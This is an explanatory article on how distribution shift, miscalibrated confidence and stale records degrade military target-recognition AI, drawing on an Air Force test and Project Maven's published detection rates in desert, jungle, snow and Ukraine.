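# Distribution shift on the battlefield: how military AI assessments go wrong when conditions change faster than the data

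## What distribution shift is and how war produces it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It is a common reason why a model that passed its tests later performs badly. Medical writers tend to call it dataset shift, engineers who work with streaming data call it drift, and *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term context shifts.

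Armed forces use such models in two main ways. A target recognition model finds and classifies military objects in images, video, radar or sonar. A decision-support system gathers, ranks or interprets information for a commander, often including the output of recognition models, but does not itself use force. Much of the appeal is that these systems can process more information than people can. Col. Jeff Pickler, who commands the US Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, told reporters that a European target set might mean processing more than 1,500 targets a day, which people could not manage, according to Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI*.

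### How a model learns, and what its test score covers

Suppose an army wants software that finds tanks in aerial photographs. People collect thousands of photographs and record what each one really shows; this checked record is called the ground-truth label. A training program runs the photographs through the model in batches, compares the model's predictions with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to bring later predictions closer to the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like, so the model relies on whatever features separated tanks from everything else in those photographs. If every tank in them stood on sand, the model could learn to use sand as one of those features.

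The developers next test the model on photographs they held back. If it reports 90 of the 100 tanks in them, its detection rate (the share of objects present that the system reports) is 90 per cent. But the held-back photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so the figure only measures how well the model does on more data of that sort. Statisticians describe such data as independent and identically distributed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the belief that data will be of this kind the closed-world assumption and note that developers often extend it to the data the system will meet in operation.

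A score of 90 per cent in a desert in June is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a forest in January, though it may still perform well there. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily find them in images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how vehicle classifiers fail, describes operational military data as low in quality and narrow in the range of environments it covers, which puts military developers at a disadvantage.

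### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the input, say a photograph, and Y for the right answer, say "tank" or "no tank". P(X) describes how often each sort of input turns up, P(Y) how often each answer is the right one, and P(Y|X) how probable each answer is once the input is known. The full pattern of inputs and answers splits in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, sets out:

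P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors moves and which stays put.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Fog is the standard military example. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes a target recognition model that may excel in clear weather and fail in fog. The fog changes the images, but a person with a good enough view would still call a tank a tank. A new camera angle, a switch from day to night, or a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate has the same effect.

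In label shift, the proportions of the classes, P(Y), change, but what each class looks like, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a road near the front where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it raises 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its flags are right. In a town where 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, it raises 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so about 27 per cent are right. The detection rate is 90 per cent in both places, so a commander who knew only that figure would have no warning that most of the flags in the town were false.

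Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct answer for the same input has changed. In the strict definition, P(X) stays the same. For example, suppose a model classifies tanks as hostile or friendly by their type, and an army captures several dozen enemy tanks and sends them back into battle with its own crews. The pictures look the same as last month's, but "hostile" is now the wrong answer for some of them. Training on more pictures with the old labels makes the problem worse because it reinforces the old answer.

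The types of shift are less distinct in practice than in the formulas. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as Bayes' rule requires. For example, a blurred shape that was probably a military vehicle on the front road is probably a delivery van in the town. In concept shift, the link between signal and fact changes, not merely the mix of things in view. Definitions also vary between authors. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of an entirely new class as label shift, which one can treat as the extreme case in which a class's share rises from zero. A model with no label for a new type of vehicle will either give it an existing label or report nothing. Different kinds of shift also tend to occur together. The first snow changes the images, and it may also change which vehicles can use the roads.

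Not every mistake is a sign of shift. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between conditions outside the system's intended domain, conditions inside it that the training data covered poorly, and cases that the data covered but the model failed to learn. A missed tank on a clear day in familiar terrain may be an example of the third.

### The stale record

A different fault, the stale record, produces errors that look much the same on a commander's screen. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks. The entry was correct when an analyst made it, but the soldiers have since left, a clinic has opened there, and nobody has changed the entry. Even if a model matches a new photograph to that building perfectly, and the software that ranks the building as a target applies its rules as designed, the stored fact is still wrong.

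*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) gives a usable test for telling the two apart, though its subject is office software. It checks each wrong answer against what was true when someone asked the question and what was true when the system last refreshed the facts it used. A wrong answer that was right at the last refresh is a freshness error, and one that was right at neither moment is a reasoning error. By that test the barracks is a freshness error, while a building that was never a barracks is an ordinary mistake in the file.

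Their experiment also tested scheduled refreshing. They simulated a company whose licences, staff and prices kept changing, and had an AI agent answer 180 questions about it. Twenty-eight days after the data store was built, the agent made 4 freshness errors with refreshing on and 45 with it off. After one day, refreshing made no difference. Exposure to stale facts depended on the interval between refreshes multiplied by the rate at which the facts changed. That relationship should also hold for target files, though one simulated company is little guide to how many of their entries are out of date.

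The two faults need different repairs. Retraining can help a model find tanks in snow, but it won't correct the barracks entry. An outdated database can also cause errors in the model if analysts copy labels from it for new training images.

### The data loop, and what slows it

To update a learned model after conditions change, someone has to collect new data, transmit them, label them, train the model on them, test the result and deploy it, and war slows each of these steps.

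War disrupts data collection first. Each sensor can watch only a limited area. Probasco and colleagues describe platforms that fill the data stream with readings from a single sensor in one area, while units elsewhere with poor communications send little. The opponent also hides its most valuable equipment, which is often its rarest. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) likewise says that the harsh, adversarial conditions of conflict make it harder to gather the data that autonomous systems need. Fresh examples are therefore likely to be scarcest for the objects a commander most wants to find.

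The data then have to be moved. Jamming can cut a drone's link, and a weak link may carry a short text report but not the video a model could learn from. Secrecy is another barrier, because material from a classified sensor can't simply pass to a network with a lower classification. In a paper, the scholar Richard Shultz and Gen. Richard Clarke, then head of US special operations, named moving data across classification levels as the biggest challenge for AI in the field, according to Defense Daily's *Integrating Data Across Classification Levels A Challenge For AI*.

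Labelling takes people who know what they are looking at. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of submarine detection, which requires someone to gather and label many images of various submarines. It also found the Department of Defense short of skilled staff. Civilian firms can hire large numbers of people from the public to label street scenes, but most of those people could not be shown secret imagery, and few could identify an armoured vehicle under a net. Nobody can walk into enemy territory to check what an object was, so even a "ground-truth" label may be only a careful analyst's opinion.

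Training itself may be one of the shorter steps. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) cites industrial reports in which a whole retraining pipeline takes hours to days. Some methods can take longer. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which proposes software for comparing tactical plans, notes that training agents by trial and error in simulation can take hours, days or weeks.

The shortage of data also affects testing, because testers need recent examples of their own. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, which leaves some foreseeable conditions untested. Even when a model can be trained in a day, gathering enough evidence to approve it can take much longer.

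The last step is deployment. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* notes that the system needs permission to run on every defence network it touches, and GAO found that the department has trouble fitting trained AI into existing weapon systems. Some units may also be out of contact. Andreas Hellander, who runs the software firm Scaleout, explained in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that in his company's design a cut-off device keeps working with its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. This is sensible engineering, but it means that two drones over the same valley may be running models of different ages.

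### Why an opponent makes it worse

An opponent, unlike the weather, changes in response to the software used against it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists adversarial shift, in which someone chooses inputs to make the system err, alongside the kinds already defined. In terms of the formulas, adversarial shift is a cause of change and not a separate kind, since an opponent can produce any of the other kinds. Nets and paint alter the pictures, decoys alter the proportions, and moving soldiers in civilian vans alters what a van indicates.

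Deliberate change does more damage than random change of the same size. A model that handles 95 disguises out of 100 looks robust if the disguises come at random, but an opponent who discovers one of the other five will use it everywhere. Successful disguises also speed up the shift, because whatever gets past the model survives for others to copy.

This has long happened in computer security, where malware writers alter their programs to get past detectors. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), detectors trained on data from July and early August caught 60 to 75 per cent of malicious programs in test weeks in October, while detectors trained on September data caught more than 95 per cent. An army can't rebuild its vehicles as quickly as a programmer can alter code, so the pace of change won't carry over directly to war, but an army can quickly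 change its paint, routes and radio habits.

### How long a model stays out of date

A simple rule connects the speed of the loop with the speed of change. Let conditions change every T days. Let L be the update time, the number of days from a change in the world to a corrected model or record in the user's hands. After each change the old model stays in service for L days; the corrected one then serves until the next change. The share of time during which the model is out of date is therefore about

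min(1, L/T)

With L = 30 and T = 90, the share is 30/90, or one third, which is about four months a year. Cutting the update time to 15 days halves the share to one sixth. If updates still take 30 days but the opponent changes every 45, the share doubles to two thirds. Once L reaches T, the share is 1, because the opponent has changed again by the time each update arrives.

Dasari's simulations use the same timing, in which the old model keeps making predictions while the new one is trained and deployed. L is longer here because it also includes the time needed to notice the change and then collect, send and label the new data. Drift monitors are meant to help people notice a change sooner by comparing a model's current inputs or outputs with a reference set. For a stored record, L depends mostly on how often someone checks it. Singh and colleagues multiply the refresh interval by the rate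 of change, which gives a quantity of the same form as L/T.

The rule assumes that changes come at regular intervals. If they come at random, T days apart on average, and each one starts its own update, the share becomes 1 − e^(−L/T). In the example, this gives 28 per cent instead of 33, so whether changes are regular makes little difference when L is well below T.

The rule also assumes that conditions change abruptly and never change back. Gradual change has no clear start, and in Dasari's tests a statistical trigger for retraining failed to detect it. When conditions recur, the rule can overstate the problem, because an army that kept last winter's model can bring it back at the first snow without repeating the whole loop.

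An out-of-date model can still be useful. If its detection rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent for the third of the year when it is out of date, its average over the year is 80 per cent. That average would look tolerable in an annual summary, but a unit that relied on the model during those months would have had a detection rate of only 60 per cent.

The assumption that T and L are independent is the least likely to hold in war. An opponent who can tell when a new model has arrived, perhaps because the opponent's decoys stop working, can change tactics that same week. T is then close to L and the share is close to 1, even though the opponent changes tactics only once per update.

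A model that adjusts itself after every example, instead of waiting for full retraining, may get round the rule if it receives the right answers promptly. Dasari found that full retraining made no practical difference to such a model in a simulation that supplied the right answer immediately after each prediction. On a battlefield, the answer may come weeks later or never.

### Four errors that result

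An out-of-date model, or an out-of-date record, can lead a commander wrong in several ways.

A miss occurs when an object is present but the model does not report it, which lowers the detection rate. Misses are hard to notice from the system's output because they leave nothing to review. They can also persist after retraining, because if analysts label only what the model flags, the objects it misses never enter the next training set.

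A late report is correct but no longer useful when it arrives. In unfamiliar conditions, a model may recognise a vehicle only at close range or after many frames of video. A drone that has lost its link may also hold the detection until the link returns. If the vehicle has driven away by then, its position on the map is out of date, even though the model identified it correctly.

In a false report, the model identifies a military object where there is none or labels a civilian object as military. Unlike a miss, a false report can be checked by people if they have time and another source to check it against. The model's stated confidence may be little help, since it may not fall when accuracy does (a failure of calibration).

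The last error occurs when someone reads the map. An area may have no reports because a working model found nothing there, because the model failed, or because no sensor covered it. Suppose an analyst gives a valley a 20 per cent chance of hiding an air-defence battery before any images arrive. If the model has a detection rate of 90 per cent and makes no false reports, an empty result lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If snow has cut the detection rate to 40 per cent, an empty result lowers it only to 13 per cent. If no sensor passed over, the chance is still 20 per cent. The valley looks the same on the map in all three cases unless the map also records coverage and expected detection rate. A pilot who assumes that an empty area is safe may therefore face several times the risk that the test score implied.

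## An Air Force test: 25 per cent accurate, 90 per cent confident

A model can be highly confident in a false report. In an often-repeated example from 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition model. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles at a near-vertical angle, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson was more worried that the model "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

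This is a spoken account of an unpublished test. It gives no sample size, and no accuracy figure for the perfect conditions in which the model had performed well. If the model was right in 5 of 20 attempts, for example, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the account doesn't show how much of the failure the angle caused.

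Later accounts of the test are less careful. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the missile to a surface-to-air missile and called the 90 per cent a "confidence interval". That term means a range around an estimate, not a model's score for its own answer. In 2026 Air Force Times reported the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", though Defense One had described only a test.

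### A new viewing angle

A new viewing angle is a covariate shift, since a missile seen from above is still a missile. A model can still fail if it relies on features that were associated with the right answer only in its training data, like the sand around the tanks. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2022) cites an experiment in which a detector's average precision on a sofa varied from 0.1 to 1, on a scale of 0 to 1, as the viewing angle changed.

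*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) notes that models trained on ground-level photographs learn to recognise things by features such as car wheels and building fronts, which a camera pointing straight down can't see. But a vertical view is not harder in itself. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compared detectors on drone images and found that they did better with the camera pointing straight down than with it tilted at 30 degrees. *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019) found the reverse of Simpson's problem. Most overhead datasets of the time contained only vertical views, and models struggled to find buildings in slanted ones. Performance seems to depend most on how far the new view is from the views in the training data.

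Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured that effect with synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. He trained a network to tell 40 civilian vehicle types apart and tested it at depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) that were missing from the training set. When trained at a single angle, the network was right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Guessing would have scored 2.5 per cent. Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same, because it left fewer images at the angle nearest the test.

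The 26 per cent figure is close to Simpson's 25 only by coincidence, since the sensors, targets and number of classes probably all differed. But Shaya's preprint shows that a change of angle alone can reduce accuracy this much. Radar may be especially sensitive to such changes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) says that even small changes of angle can alter which parts of a target reflect most strongly.

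Larger and more general models still have this problem. In *RSLiveBench-UAV*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on questions about vehicles in drone images and found that performance still varied with height and camera pitch. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 12 models they present as representative, scored about 60 out of 100 overall.

### Why the confidence stays high

A typical classifier first gives each class it knows a raw score. It then converts the scores into percentages with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

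confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the raw score for class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose a model's only classes are "missile", "truck" and "empty ground", and a familiar image gets raw scores of 5, 2.5 and 1. The confidence in "missile" is 91 per cent. A strange image then gets 1, −1.5 and −3. Every score is four points lower, so the image fits every class less well. The confidence in "missile" is still 91 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The percentage shows how the known classes compare with one another, but not whether the image resembles anything in the training data, so researchers have developed separate methods to flag unfamiliar inputs.

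Confidence can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a very common kind of network whose raw scores change linearly within each region of possible inputs. Far enough out in one direction, each score changes at a constant rate, so the differences between scores generally keep growing. Doubling the scores in the example to 10, 5 and 2 raises the confidence from 91 to 99.3 per cent.

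This result doesn't prove that Simpson's model had to be overconfident, because an ordinary photograph taken from above is not infinitely far from one taken at a slant, and Simpson didn't say what kind of network the model was.

### The size of the gap

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

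ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also report a simpler signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. If Simpson's 90 per cent was the model's average confidence, the signed gap was

0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points.

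The ECE must then also have been at least 65 points, no matter how the individual scores were spread, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the signed figure but not in the ECE.

Simpson's words could also mean that the model marked 90 per cent of its answers as confident. If so, no one can work out the calibration error, but the result is hardly more reassuring, because with only 25 per cent of the answers right, at least 65 per cent were both confident and wrong.

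### What an 80 per cent threshold lets through

Suppose an operator accepts every report with a confidence above 80 per cent and checks the others by hand. If the model is calibrated, at least 80 per cent of the accepted reports will be right, so the rule appears to limit errors to one in five accepted reports.

Suppose an operator accepts every report that scores above 80, and receives 1,000 reports with an average confidence of 90 per cent, of which 250 are right. If every report scores about 90, the operator accepts all 1,000, and 750 are wrong. The best case for the operator is that the scores vary and the correct reports have the highest ones. Even then, at least 500 reports must score above 80, because if fewer did, the average would be below 90 even if they all scored 100. At least half of the reports the operator accepts are therefore wrong.

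A stricter threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in new settings, points out that correct detections can receive low scores after a shift, so a threshold also discards some of them. A threshold doesn't help with missed objects either, because they have no confidence score at all, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes.

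### What later research found

Researchers were already studying this problem when Simpson spoke. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared how well different methods estimate uncertainty when data shift. They believed it was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind.

Lehmann and colleagues give some of the closest recent evidence, though they tested artificial cloud, noise and blur rather than new angles. They compared 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for a simple classifier to use. Half of the encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images and most of the others on everyday photographs. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent at the third of five levels of cloud and 15 per cent at the fifth. No model could be expected to classify ground hidden by complete cloud cover.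 A calibrated model would have reported low confidence, but almost all of those tested became more overconfident as the images got worse.

They also tested whether operators could avoid the errors by setting aside the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence. This made the remaining answers more accurate on clean images, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the images got worse, because many wrong answers also had high confidence scores. For an operator who relies on a confidence threshold, this matters more than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, because the operator can no longer use the scores to separate good reports from bad ones.

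Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on photographs, with an average ECE of 0.40 against 0.24 at the third level of cloud. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the specialised encoders produce nearly the same internal numbers for a damaged image as for a clean one, so the classifier stays about as confident. Their evidence is a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its internal numbers also barely changed.

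Other results are more encouraging. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models stayed much better calibrated than older ones on damaged photographs, and that one family, ConvNeXt, remained underconfident even under severe shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with mostly real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

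These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Lehmann and colleagues, who trained only the final classifier on frozen encoders and increased the damage until accuracy was very low. Extreme overconfidence under shift is common but not inevitable, and a good record on photographs or medical scans is weak evidence of how a model will behave on military imagery.

### Why a correction fitted on old data can fail

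The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a single number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 5, 2.5 and 1 become 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5, and the confidence in "missile" falls from 91 to 70 per cent. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T to fit labelled examples held back from training.

Those examples normally come from the old conditions. Suppose Simpson's model had been right 90 per cent of the time on oblique views, and its confidence had matched its accuracy at every level. The best T would have been about 1, which changes nothing, and the near-vertical images would still have received scores of about 90. Lehmann and colleagues found much the same. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images improved calibration on clean images, but at the third level of cloud the average ECE of the satellite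 and aerial encoders rose from 0.400 to 0.403.

Developers could fit a new temperature, T, to the new conditions, but *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that choosing it properly takes labelled data from those conditions, and such data are scarce in war. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) explains that temperature scaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the scores contain no signal that distinguishes them. If scaling lowered every score to about 25 per cent, the operator would know to distrust the model but not which quarter of its reports to keep. Better calibration also doesn't restore lost performance. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which a more flexible correction improved calibration, but the fog still made the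 detector worse at locating objects.

Roschewitz and colleagues partly avoided the need for new labels by adding a small number of unrelated pictures, close-ups of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. But it sometimes made calibration on familiar data substantially worse, and it often did harm when they combined several models.

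### Whether the training data were at fault

Simpson said that the overconfidence was "not the algorithm's fault" and that "we fed it the wrong training data". The wrong training data explains the 25 per cent accuracy better than it explains the 90 per cent confidence.

Shaya's results support it for accuracy. When he gave the network training images of most vehicle types at the test angle, it recognised those types 69 to 86 per cent of the time. But with a 45-degree gap, it recognised the remaining types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle, and it usually mistook them for a type it had seen at that angle. A few near-vertical pictures of common missiles could therefore have improved the Air Force's overall score while making rare missiles harder to identify.

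Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, attributes this kind of brittleness to training data that shows too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images, because real pictures of an opponent's missiles are scarce. But Shaya cautions that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones.

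The high confidence is partly a result of how models are designed and trained. Hein and colleagues changed only the training method and greatly reduced confidence far from the training data, without hurting performance on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to a network can stop its confidence from growing without limit on data far from the training set. On ordinary image tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues halved the calibration error on two shifted datasets with a training method that penalises extreme certainty. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a 40 per cent cut in calibration error on a set of tissue images, again without data from the new conditions.

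No one has reported trying these methods on Simpson's model, and some of them worsen calibration on familiar data. But they show that the same training images can produce more or less overconfidence depending on how developers build and train the model. Operators can also limit the damage without changing the model, because they usually know the sensor's angle. Shaya proposes comparing that angle with those in the training library and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. In Simpson's test, such a rule could have held back the near-vertical images before anyone looked at a confidence score.

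## Project Maven: recognition rates in desert, snow and Ukraine

The Air Force test was a single experiment, but reporters have published accuracy figures from several points in the history of Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017. The programme used its recognition models in the Middle East, then in the Philippines and then in Ukraine.

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Col. Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps ran it until late 2021. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the name now covers a set of recognition models and the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the data company Palantir that puts the models' detections on a map with other intelligence. The published accuracy figures are for the models, while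 most of the figures for 2026 are for the larger system.

### The 2017 trial

In December 2017 the team tried its first models on video from ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. After a few days the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time, rising to about 80 per cent just over a week in, after several software updates. Both figures come from Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), first published by Defense One. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* later repeated only the 80 per cent figure.

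Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, told Defense One that the new footage differed from the training video in ways such as extra scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, so the new footage should have been fairly familiar. Analysts corrected the software when it misidentified objects, and the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days.

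The article doesn't give the number of objects or define "correctly", which could mean that the model found 80 of every 100 objects present or that 80 of every 100 reports were right. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

That ambiguity may be why accounts of Maven's first months disagree. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong, and that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the same book, adds that early models labelled clouds as flying school buses. The Somali deployment may not be the one Defense One described, and Defense One relied heavily on the general in charge.

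### Jungle, then snow

Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, because people there appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, and put the Philippine figure at 30 per cent or lower. The change of background was a covariate shift. The new objects may have included classes that the models had never learned.

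After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, detection scores dropped again, to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models failed to recognise tanks, and objects in snow. They also missed tanks that had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use them to judge whether a strike had worked. The team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. The scores then began to rise, though Manson doesn't say how far or how fast. If the suppliers scored the models on current images, melting snow may explain part of the rise.

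New training data were costly. One model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The team narrowed more than 1,500 models down to about two dozen for Ukraine. It had first asked volunteers from the armed forces to label images, but their work was inconsistent, and some scrawled expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

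Maven still became useful in Ukraine within months. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", which often gave a potential target's approximate location and the time it was seen. According to Kraus, the corps passed on 70 targets on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on its busiest day. A model with a low detection rate can still produce hundreds of targets if it searches enough ground, so these counts don't show how many Maven missed.

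### Where the 84, 60 and 30 come from

The best-known figures date from early 2024. According to York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. Despite the headline, York credits these numbers to Bloomberg. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that the 84 and 60 per cent figures came from tests and that the people tested were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It applies both figures to "objects" rather than tanks.

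Neither summary says how many images the analysts saw or how long they had to look at them. Neither gives a figure for people in snow, so comparing 84% with 30% compares people in unspecified conditions with a model in snow. The 30% figure is also odd for its date, because the suppliers had retrained the models two years earlier. Either retraining had done little to improve recognition in snow or Bloomberg's figure was an old one. Manson, the source of the Philippine and Ukrainian figures, covered Maven for Bloomberg, so the later numbers may not independently confirm the earlier ones.

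By then the United States was using such models in combat. A defence official told Bloomberg News that algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes on 2 February 2024 (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*).

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, gives independent evidence of the weather effect, though without numbers. In interviews she and her team conducted between June 2023 and February 2024, soldiers in the corps recalled noticing that an algorithm got worse as the weather shifted. They worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. Probasco describes this repair as rapid, whereas the corps's normal 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback would have used up most of a winter.

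### Maven in 2026

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland has since signed a contract for it (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

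Counts of Project Maven's data feeds vary. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) gives more than 150. CSIS cites her 2024 count of 179 for US Central Command alone, and adds that industry sources say the number has since risen significantly.

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models had raised it to 5,000. These are one official's estimates of capacity. The actual pace in the 2026 war with Iran was lower. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, although CSIS puts the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. (The strike on a school in Minab on the first day appears to involve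 a stale record, a different fault.)

Maven added language models after its recognition models, for different tasks. In late 2024 it gained Anthropic's model, Claude, which commanders could use to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and turned to other suppliers. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. But those patterns leave out whatever the recognition model missed, unless another feed, such as an intercepted radio signal, supplies it.

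None of these accounts gives a newer detection rate. CSIS describes the system's performance as dramatically better than in 2024, but its evidence concerns features and targeting speed. The recognition models have probably improved too, but no published figure shows by how much, in snow or elsewhere. Manson told The Wire China that a collection effort begun in 2023 had produced a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera.

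*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections in every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching an area 10 kilometres by 10 kilometres would produce 1,000 false reports. If the area held 20 tanks and the model found 12 of them, about one report in 84 would correctly identify a tank.

### What "nothing detected" is worth

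The older percentages still help to show how a low detection rate affects a commander's picture of the ground. This example treats them as detection rates and assumes for now that the model makes no false reports. A commander looking at 100 forest clearings who thinks each has an even chance of holding a tank would expect about 50 of them to hold one.

At a detection rate of 60 per cent, the model finds 30 of the tanks and misses 20. On the screen 70 clearings look empty, and 20 of those hold a tank, which is 29 per cent. In snow, at 30 per cent, the model finds 15 and misses 35. Now 85 clearings look empty and 35 of them hold a tank, or 41 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of a tank before the search and d is the detection rate,

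P(tank | nothing detected) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the chance of a tank was 50 per cent before the flight, an empty result at 60 per cent detection lowers it to 29 per cent. In snow, the chance falls only to 41 per cent. At 10 per cent detection, the lowest score from Ukraine, it is still 47 per cent, so the commander has learned almost nothing from the flight. At the soldiers' 84 per cent detection rate, it falls to 14 per cent.

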